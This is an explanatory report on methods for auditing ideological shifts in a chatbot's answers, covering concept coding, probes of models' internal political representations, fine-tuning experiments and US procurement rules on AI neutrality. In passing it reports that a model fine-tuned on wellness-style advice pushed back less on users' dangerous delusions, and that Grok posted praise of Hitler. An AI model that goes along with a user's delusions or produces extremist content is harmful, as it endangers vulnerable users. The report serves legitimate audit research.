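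A measure may be able to separate socialists from conservatives by their stances alone. A harder check would be whether it can separate two groups of liberals who support many of the same policies but disagree about whether markets or welfare should count for more.

Planted shifts test how small a change the audit can detect. The auditor takes two sets of baseline answers and replaces a known share of one set with answers that have a different configuration. The table uses the rent-cap example, with answers from the original prompt A as the baseline and answers from prompt B as the replacements. It assumes 40 independent answers in each set, perfect coding and the usual 5 per cent threshold.

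| Share of answers replaced | True divergence in bits | Chance of detecting it |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.015 | 16% |
| 50% | 0.053 | 51% |
| 75% | 0.111 | 85% |
| 100% | 0.193 | 98% |

If repeated trials with half the answers replaced detected the change only a quarter of the time, the coding would be losing information. Someone who has not seen the codebook should write or select the replacement answers. Otherwise the trials may show only that the labelling model can recognise the codebook's own examples.

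Negative controls are questions whose scores should not change after training. For example, Graham and colleagues asked their models whether jigsaw puzzles are relaxing or tedious. Training on economics hardly affected the scores for such questions, which suggests that a new writing style alone does not explain the change in political scores.

The same control gave a much worse result in their experiment on food safety. They trained GPT-4.1 on accurate advice written in the voice of a wellness magazine, then scored its answers from 0 (scientific) to 1 (credulous). Scores rose by 0.48 on health questions and by 0.27 on the control questions, so part of the measured credulity was probably tone. But the model also pushed back less when users described dangerous delusions (0.58 out of 1, down from 0.74), so tone does not explain the whole change.

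#### Predicting answers to new questions

If a configuration is more than a summary of the answers already coded, it should help to predict new ones. Suppose the library's new prompt produces answers that connect liberty with property. Before asking about public grants for evening classes, the auditor could predict that the model will support them less often under the new prompt than under the old one. Someone guessing at random would get at least nine of ten such predictions right only about 1 per cent of the time, if the predictions are independent.

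A second person should make predictions from the stance labels alone. If those predictions are just as accurate, coding the concepts has added nothing for this purpose. *What Helps Language Models Predict Human Beliefs* (2025) similarly compares how useful demographics and earlier stances are to a model predicting a person's beliefs.

The new questions should include some that party loyalty doesn't settle, because an auditor who asked only about party-linked issues could succeed by guessing which party the answers resemble. In *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer* (2026), models predicted survey answers with more than 60 per cent accuracy when the questions were closely tied to party, such as which party is more competent, but with 40 to 60 per cent accuracy for political participation and the economic outlook. The study explains this difference through Converse's idea of constraint.

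### Objections to counting concepts

Freeden calls studies of ideologies "exercises in interpretation, not in description". In his view, nobody can describe even a meal or a protest march unambiguously, because every account selects some facts and gives them different weights. A table of percentages can make an audit look like plain description and hide choices such as coding a parent's right as authority rather than liberty.

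That argument applies to every reading of a text, with or without numbers. A codebook at least puts the choices in writing, so a critic can change an entry and repeat the count. If the critic recodes the parent's right as liberty and the shift remains, the shift does not depend on that choice. But the count misses anything the codebook leaves out, including irony and the order of points in an argument. So someone should also read a sample of whole answers without the codebook, and the audit should report any disagreement between that reading and the numbers.

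Freeden also wants researchers to notice silences, meaning ideas that are missing where one would expect them. Comparing two prompts cannot reveal a concept that is missing from both sets of answers. Party texts on the same questions can also help here. If every party's housing policy discusses homelessness and the chatbot never does, the omission is worth reporting as part of the baseline, even though it is not a shift.

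#### Short answers and fragments

Ideologies now circulate in slogans and short posts more than in books, and Freeden asks "how many tweets transform a message into an ideology?" A 100-word reply from the library's chatbot is a similar fragment. The audit has an advantage over a collection of tweets because its 800 answers per prompt come from one model under similar instructions. Auditors can test whether such fragments add up to a recognisable ideology by drawing 5, 20 or 50 passages of 100 words from each party's texts and checking whether the coding tells the parties apart. If that takes 50 passages, auditors should not draw conclusions about ideology from ten short answers.

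A harder problem is that the same fragment can fit several ideologies, as equality of opportunity now does. Collecting more answers may not solve this, but the auditor can describe the change without naming an ideology. Freeden says that naming "imposes straitjackets", and recommends frequently sampling "shifting alignments, new additions and sudden disappearances". Reporting that liberty now appears with belonging instead of individual choice fits this advice better than reporting that the chatbot has become nationalist.

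#### Disputed cores

Scholars disagree about which concepts are core to an ideology, as Eccleshall and Freeden do over equality in liberalism. These disagreements affect a known-group check, because the auditor has to say in advance what each party's texts should look like, but they don't affect a comparison between two prompts. The auditor could ask several specialists to write down their expectations separately, then count only the points on which they agree. If they agree on very little, the check can show that the measure separates the parties but not that it identifies their core concepts.

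### Whether models connect political ideas

The most basic objection is that a model may have no stable arrangement of ideas to shift. In *Triangles, Justice, and AI*, Asghari and Biały (2025) think that a language model most likely contains many rough and incompatible pictures of the world, since it can write in the voices of people who contradict one another. If so, a prompt may select one of several arrangements rather than alter a single one. This is another reason to report a change in the model's answers rather than in the model itself.

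Asghari and Biały tested whether models could apply a political theory to a case they had not seen. They described a world of thinking geometric shapes in which shapes with fewer angles can join the Highest Council more easily. No shape chooses its number of angles. They asked seven models from 2024 how to make this world just according to John Rawls, who allows inequalities only if they benefit the worst off, and according to Robert Nozick, who accepts any inequality that arises without violating rights.

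Five models applied Rawls correctly and four applied Nozick correctly. Two of the smaller models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, attributed Rawls's ideas to Nozick. Only QwQ-32B, an early reasoning model, recalled and applied both theories and also questioned its own answers. At one point it suggested that the council could be just if its triangles and squares adopted policies that helped the shapes with more angles.

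The result is now mainly of historical interest. The researchers graded the answers themselves, used a single scenario, and acknowledged that a conversational style can make an answer seem more thoughtful. The prompt also named Rawls, so the result is evidence that a model can apply a connected set of ideas on request, but not that its ordinary answers about housing or schools depend on one.

#### Training on one subject and testing on others

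A more revealing test is to change a model's answers on one subject and then check its answers on others. Graham and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on small sets of questions and answers that named no parties or politicians and passed OpenAI's moderation check. They then asked it about unrelated subjects, including criminal justice, the environment and health. GPT-4.1 scored each answer from 0 (right) to 1 (left), and the results were nearly identical when three other models re-scored the answers.

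| Training data | Examples | Average shift on other subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Right-leaning economics | 200 | −0.186 |
| Left-leaning economics | 200 | +0.168 |
| Right-leaning business and finance advice | 62 | −0.135 |
| Left-leaning business and finance advice | 62 | +0.131 |
| Workplace advice with a focus on diversity | 50 | +0.152 |

Even training the model on 100 short answers expressing a preference for country music over hip-hop and similar genres changed its results on political tests. It moved from the left-libertarian to the right-authoritarian quadrant of the Political Compass. On a German voting guide, the original model agreed most with the Greens, while the country-music version agreed most with the far-right AfD. Neither test needs a judge, so a biased judge cannot explain the result.

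Some of the movement after economics training came from something other than the political slant. A version trained on balanced economics scored slightly further right on the Political Compass's economic scale (−3.50) than the version trained on right-leaning economics (−4.00). The same thing happened with Gemma 3 12B, a smaller model, where the balanced texts produced an average shift of −0.060 and the right-leaning ones −0.039. The gap between the left-trained and right-trained versions is therefore better evidence of the slant's effect than either version's distance from the original model. That gap was 6 points on the Political Compass and 0.126 for Gemma.

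The links between subjects could also be shallower than an ideology. Models trained on right-leaning texts became more likely to choose "right", "clockwise" or "starboard" in questions about physical directions (54 to 55 per cent of the time, up from 47 per cent), which looks like an association between words. Graham and colleagues think the model partly infers what kind of person would give the training answers and then answers as that person. Country music fans may be a familiar social type in the training data even if no argument connects country music to border control. The study scored how far answers leaned but not how they used concepts such as liberty or equality, so it can't distinguish a social stereotype from an arrangement of concepts.

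Audits usually concern prompts, which had less consistent effects than fine-tuning. Graham and colleagues put five of the training examples in the original model's system prompt and told it to keep the same perspective on all topics. With right-leaning examples, answers about economics moved by −0.21, nearly as far as after fine-tuning (−0.26), but the average shift on ten other subjects was about −0.01. Left-leaning examples moved answers on most of the other subjects by about 0.15. An auditor therefore cannot assume whether a slanted prompt about one subject will affect answers on others.

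### Measuring political perspective inside a model

Asghari and Biały suggest looking for Freeden's maps of concepts inside the model. As a model processes text, it computes lists of numbers called activations. Researchers can train a probe, a simple formula that predicts a property of the text from these numbers. A linear probe multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results.

In *Linear Representations of Political Perspective Emerge in Large Language Models*, Kim, Evans and Schein (2025) asked three small models to write a statement by each of 552 American politicians. They trained probes on the models' activations to predict each politician's position on a liberal-conservative scale derived from voting records. On politicians left out of the training, the best probe for each model had a rank correlation of about 0.85 with the true positions. For Llama 2, a combination of 32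 probes trained only on politicians also predicted the slant of news outlets (0.80). Changing the relevant activations made the models' essays more liberal or more conservative.

The prompts contained the politicians' names, so the probes may have detected what the models had learned about well-known people. The prediction for news outlets is stronger evidence that the probes detected something more general. An auditor who trains a probe should also repeat the study's check with randomly shuffled scores, because a probe that can predict those is not measuring politics.

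*Probing Political Ideology in Large Language Models* (Zhang, 2025) has since examined whether such representations carry over to other tasks, and Nourji (2026) has extended the method to the European Parliament.

Tam (2026), in *The Amplifying Mirror*, used 190,491 tweets by members of Congress to find a partisan direction in Llama 3.1 8B, a combination of activations that separates Republican from Democratic text. The probe had an AUC of 0.945. When Tam asked the model for the author's party, it was right 64.4 per cent of the time. AUC and accuracy are different measures, but the results suggest that the model's activations contain political information missing from its answers. Some of that information may be about topic, since the two parties tend to tweet about different subjects.

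Tam then pushed the activations both ways along this direction while the model completed 150 political sentences. This sometimes reversed the model's stance. But with "Repealing Obamacare would", pushing either way produced opposition to repeal. One completion quoted a Democratic senator and the other cited medical associations. Removing the direction still left a political lean in some answers, so a single axis did not contain all of the model's partisanship. Hu, Yang and colleagues argue in *Fine-Grained Interpretation of Political Opinions in Large Language Models* that a single axis can confuse different concepts, and they learn separate directions for several political dimensions.

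#### Links between concepts

Kozlowski, Mintz and Lee (2026) ran the closest internal test of Freeden's theory so far in *Persona Perspectives*. They gave eight models a one-line system prompt, either "Respond as an American liberal Democrat" or "Respond as an American conservative Republican". They then measured how 33 scales, such as good to bad and collective to individual, lined up with one another in each model's activations.

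In Llama 3.1 8B, the liberal prompt aligned "collective" with "good", "strong" and "successful", with cosine similarities between 0.29 and 0.38. Under the conservative prompt, these similarities fell almost to zero (0.02 to 0.07). The prompt changed which concepts the model associated with each other, not just its position on a left-right scale.

Kozlowski and colleagues also ran a known-group check. They trained word embeddings separately on liberal and conservative news, podcasts and campaign emails, and compared how the same scales aligned in each. The differences in alignment between the two sets of texts correlated at 0.64, on average, with the differences between the two prompts. Prompts that only named a role therefore reproduced some of the links found in real partisan writing.

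An internal measure could show whether the model uses a link between two ideas when it produces an answer, which the answers alone can't confirm. Liberty and belonging may appear together in many answers because the question or the requested style calls for both. Kozlowski and colleagues pushed Llama's activations along one scale, such as soft to hard, and recorded how its ratings of words changed on another, such as good to bad. They did this with a liberal prompt and a conservative one, and each prompt's own pattern of links predicted these side effects better than the other prompt's pattern did (0.59 against 0.44 for the liberal prompt, and 0.74 against 0.57 for the conservative one). An auditor could run the same test on liberty and belonging. Internal measures could also help when answers are too short or too guarded to code.

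Probes are less useful for finding out what a model "really" believes behind a role. Kozlowski and colleagues trained probes for truth and morality on uncontroversial statements, with the model given no role. When the model had a political role, the probes remained mostly accurate on such statements, but their readings of controversial statements changed with the role. For typically conservative moral positions, the median probability of "acceptable" was 3 to 21 per cent under the liberal prompt and 67 to 97 per cent under the conservative one, depending on the probe. An auditor therefore has to check a probe separately under each prompt, as with a labelling model.

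All these methods require access to a model's activations, which companies that sell models through an online service generally don't provide. If the library's chatbot runs on such a service, the auditor could test both system prompts on an open-weight model, but the result would only suggest what might be happening in the chatbot's model.

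## Combining the three methods in one audit

Keyword filters, stance classifiers and configurational coding need only a model's answers, so the library's auditor can use all three even if the chatbot runs on a commercial service. The methods assess different things and make different kinds of mistakes.

| | Keyword filter | Stance classifier | Configurational analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit judged | One text | One text and one proposition | Two sets of coded answers |
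| Question answered | Does the text contain a listed word? | Which side does the text take? | Do the answers use, rank, define or link concepts differently? |
| Cost per answer | Almost nothing | One call to a language model, usually less than a cent | One or more calls, plus about five minutes for each answer that a person codes |
| Need for expert judgement | Choosing the words | Writing propositions and checking a sample of labels | Writing the codebook, coding a sample and interpreting the result |
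| Typical false alarm | A slur quoted in order to explain it | A shorter answer that leaves out the other side and so looks more partisan | A new topic or tone coded as a new value |
| Typical miss | Hostility in polite words | The same position for different reasons | The same values with a slanted choice of facts |

A safety classifier could replace the keyword filter, but it would pass the same political changes.

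### Five cases

Suppose users ask the library's chatbot whether the town should turn an empty hotel into a hostel for asylum seekers. Under the old prompt, a typical answer is "Yes. People who have fled danger need somewhere safe to live." The table shows five invented answers, each typical of a set collected under a different new prompt. In the example with the quoted slur, users asked for a summary of the debate instead of an opinion, and the summaries under the old prompt mentioned hostile signs without quoting them.

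| Case | Typical new answer | Keyword filter | Stance classifier | Configurational coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quoted slur | Residents are divided. Some put up signs saying "[slur] out", and others offered to help. | Flags it | Neutral, as before | No change |
| Reversed position | No. People who have fled danger need somewhere safe to live, and this hotel has no fire escape. | Passes it | Changes from "for" to "against" | No change |
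| Different values | Yes. The owner should be free to let rooms to anyone. | Passes it | "For", as before | The owner's liberty replaces safety |
| Both change | No. A town should look after the people who grew up there first. | Passes it | Changes from "for" to "against" | Belonging replaces safety |
| New topic | Yes. People who have fled danger need somewhere safe to live. The Victorian front should stay, because it is part of the town's history. | Passes it | "For", as before | Tradition appears alongside safety |

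The quoted slur is a false alarm, which a person can confirm by reading the answer. The operator may still want to know that the chatbot now repeats slurs, but the politics of its summaries have not changed.

The filter and the stance classifier give the same results for both answers that oppose the hostel. Coding separates them, and so would a question about a hostel that meets the fire regulations. The new answer should support the hostel if the original objection was only to the missing fire escape, but should still oppose it if the original reason was that local people come first.

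The fire escape also shows that coding can miss a slanted choice of facts. The auditor should check whether the fire escape is really missing, then look at which facts the new answers mention on other questions. If these answers include practical objections to hostels, mosques and language schools but never to car parks, the choice of facts is slanted even though the stated values have not changed. The stance labels would reveal this, because the positions would all move in one direction.

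When the answer defends the owner's freedom, only the coding detects a change. That change would matter if the owner decided to open a casino instead, because the new answer contains no reason to prefer a hostel.

The chatbot might bring up the Victorian front because the new prompt tells it to mention planning rules. To check whether its values have changed too, the auditor can ask about the front under the old prompt. If the chatbot also supports keeping the front for its history under that prompt, only the topic has changed.

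These readings are predictions based on how the tools work. No published study appears to have run a keyword filter, a stance classifier and configurational coding on the same model outputs. *When Harmless Words Harm* comes closest, but it relied on the models' own refusals instead of a separate filter. Bruinsma and colleagues' Swedish texts would be a good starting point for a direct comparison because they already have stance labels. Researchers would only need to run a filter on them and code a sample.

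### An order of work

The audit should start with the fastest tools. The library can run its filter or safety classifier on all 1,600 answers in a few minutes, and someone can read the ones it flags. Flagged answers should stay in the audit. If the new prompt produces more quotations that trigger flags, deleting the flagged answers will itself create a difference between the two sets.

Next, the auditor runs the stance classifier on political answers only. The library's 20 test questions are all political, but an auditor working from real conversations would first have to pick out the political ones, using the same rule for both prompts. The auditor can use the classifier's labels again later to check whether the model's positions changed along with its reasons.

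Coding comes last because people have to check the labelling model's work. If they code three of the ten answers to each combination of question and wording, they will code 240 answers per prompt and 480 in all. At five minutes each, this would take one coder 40 hours, compared with 133 hours for every answer. If there are four possible main reasons and the answers are independent, 240 answers per prompt would give an 80 per cent chance of detecting a divergence of about 0.016 bits, roughly a twelfth of the one in the rent-cap example. The real chance would be lower because answers to the same wording resemble one another.

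The sample has to be random within each combination. An auditor who coded only the questions on which the stance changed would never see the answer about the owner's freedom.

Some prompt changes justify coding even if the less laborious tools find nothing. These include a new persona, a list of values to follow, and instructions about tone, since xAI blamed lines of that kind for Grok's posts in July 2025. User complaints that the chatbot "sounds different" on politics also justify coding, although they may turn out to be about style.

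The coding often isn't worth doing. A chatbot that only gives opening hours and renews loans has little or no ideological configuration to code. For a voting guide, stance labels are enough. If a chatbot has started praising Hitler, its operator should withdraw the prompt at once and can study the chatbot's concepts afterwards. Coding is also a poor use of time when there are only ten short answers per prompt, or when trained coders still can't agree on what the answers mean. If the stance results alone are bad enough to make the library drop its new prompt, coding would explain the problem but wouldn't change the decision.

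### Reporting a shift

A report should let someone who distrusts the auditor repeat the work. For the library, the main findings might read like this:

> The library asked its chatbot 20 questions under the old and new system prompts. It used four wordings of each prompt and collected ten answers to each question under each wording. The appendices contain all the questions, prompts and answers, the exact model version, the settings and dates, and the codebook. Liberty was the main reason in 35 per cent of the old answers and 20 per cent of the new ones. Belonging rose from 15 to 30 per cent, while welfare and order stayed at 30 and 20 per cent. The divergence between the old and new prompts was 0.033 bits, compared with 0.006, 0.009 and 0.012 bits for the three ways of splitting the old prompt's wordings into pairs. Each divergence compares sets of 400 answers. Positions did not change by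 more than the noise floor. Two people coded 480 answers without knowing which prompt produced them. Their kappa was 0.78 for the main reason and 0.61 for meanings. The labelling model matched their agreed main reason in 88 per cent of the old answers and 86 per cent of the new ones.

Readers need the baseline figures to judge whether 0.033 bits is large. They also need separate kappas because they may accept the finding about main reasons but reasonably doubt one about meanings.

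The report should also include a few pairs of answers to the same question. The auditor should draw them at random, because the most striking pair will make almost any shift look dramatic. Including a pair in which nothing changed also helps. The report should state what the new prompt was meant to do, who wrote it and who paid for the audit.

### The US order on ideological neutrality

The library's findings would not show whether the new answers are better or worse. Some readers might think the old answers neglected community, and others might dislike the new emphasis on belonging. Somebody has to decide which changes count as faults, and the US government has tried to do this for the models it buys.

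In July 2025 President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025). It requires any language model that federal agencies buy to be developed according to two principles. The first, "truth-seeking", requires models to answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty. The second, "ideological neutrality", requires them to be "neutral, nonpartisan tools" that do not manipulate answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers must not intentionally build in partisan judgements unless these are "prompted by or otherwise readily accessible to the end user".

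The order cites one model that changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and the Founding Fathers in images, and another that refused to celebrate the achievements of white people while doing so for other groups. Supporters could also point to the many studies that place most models left of centre. A government has good reason not to give its staff tools with a hidden slant, and the order applies only to what agencies buy.

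The difficulty is the order's definition of DEI. It includes suppressing facts about race or sex, which people of most political views would call a fault, but also the "incorporation of concepts" such as intersectionality, unconscious bias and systemic racism. An auditor who used this list as a codebook would not separate answers that explain intersectionality from answers that argue from it, a distinction Joseph and colleagues made in their labels. The list also omits colour-blindness, the rival ideology in their study. An answer that attributes a pay gap to systemic racism would therefore count as ideological, while one that says the country has moved beyond race might not, although both rest on disputed claims. The neutrality principle is broader than the list, since DEI is only its example, and a hidden right-wing slant would also violate it.

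The exception for disclosed judgements is easier to audit than neutrality because the auditor doesn't have to decide what a neutral answer would be. Under the order, vendors can meet this part of the principle by disclosing a system prompt, specifications or evaluations. An auditor can run a model with and without its system prompt, measure the shift and check whether the disclosure accounts for it. A political shift is weak evidence that anyone intended one, since Graham and colleagues' model moved to the right after training on a preference for country music.

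#### From the order to contracts

The Office of Management and Budget's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), the official guidance on the order, repeats the neutrality principle but drops the words "such as DEI". Agencies must ask vendors for a way to report answers that violate the principles and for documents such as a model card, which summarises a model's training, risks and test scores. They may also ask for system prompts, details of safety filters, and the methods and results of bias tests. The guidance suggests testing models with pairs of prompts on political topics, but this method can miss a change in a model's reasons. According to a footnote, neutrality is probably less relevant than truth-seeking for a tool that summarises cybersecurity incidents. The guidance expires after two years unless the office extends it.

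Hickok (2026), writing in Lawfare, criticised the guidance for letting vendors evaluate themselves. The General Services Administration (GSA), which handles purchasing for many agencies, took the opposite approach in the first draft of its contract clause, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). The draft would have let the government test models for "unsolicited ideological content" with its own benchmarks, without having to disclose its data or methods. A vendor that failed could have lost its contract without seeing the equivalent of a codebook. The draft also restored the reference to DEI and left out the exception for disclosed judgements.

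GSA revised the clause in June. According to Crowell's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026), a law firm's summary, the new draft dropped DEI again and required the government to give contractors written notice of a violation, with enough information to understand the finding. Critics were still dissatisfied. EPIC (2026), a privacy group, joined three other organisations in asking GSA to remove the "ill-defined" principles. The software trade group BSA called the principles infeasible to implement. Another industry group, quoted by Will (2026) in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*, objected that contractors who merely supply another company's model cannot "guarantee model neutrality".

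The final clause took effect on 19 October 2026, with formal rulemaking still to come. As Will (2026) reports in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, the clause no longer bans "partisan or ideological judgments" but requires contractors to make "reasonable efforts" towards accuracy and objectivity. They must also tell the government within seven days about any material change that "materially increases" a model's bias. To follow this reporting rule, a contractor needs a baseline, a measure of bias and a noise floor.

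The government kept its right to test for "unsolicited ideological content". Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, told Will (2026), in *‘Hallelujah’*, that she welcomes tests for bias but doesn't know exactly what that phrase means. She worries that officials could label some content ideological and then refuse to work with a company. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology thinks the final version leaves less room for political misuse than the earlier ones, but still "a little bit of room". The order remains in force. Harper (2026) reports in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* that on 20 October the Pentagon told its buyers that compliance is mandatory and gave them contract templates that each part of the department can adapt.

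Configurational coding would make such tests more precise, but it would not settle who writes the standard, and it could make a political choice look technical. An agency that wanted to penalise a lawful view could label one side's concepts "ideological" in its codebook, treat the other side's as normal, and still report precise scores with high coder agreement. Publishing the codebook would at least expose this. Officials could also ask, before adopting the rule, whether they would accept the same contract clause if their opponents had chosen the list of concepts.
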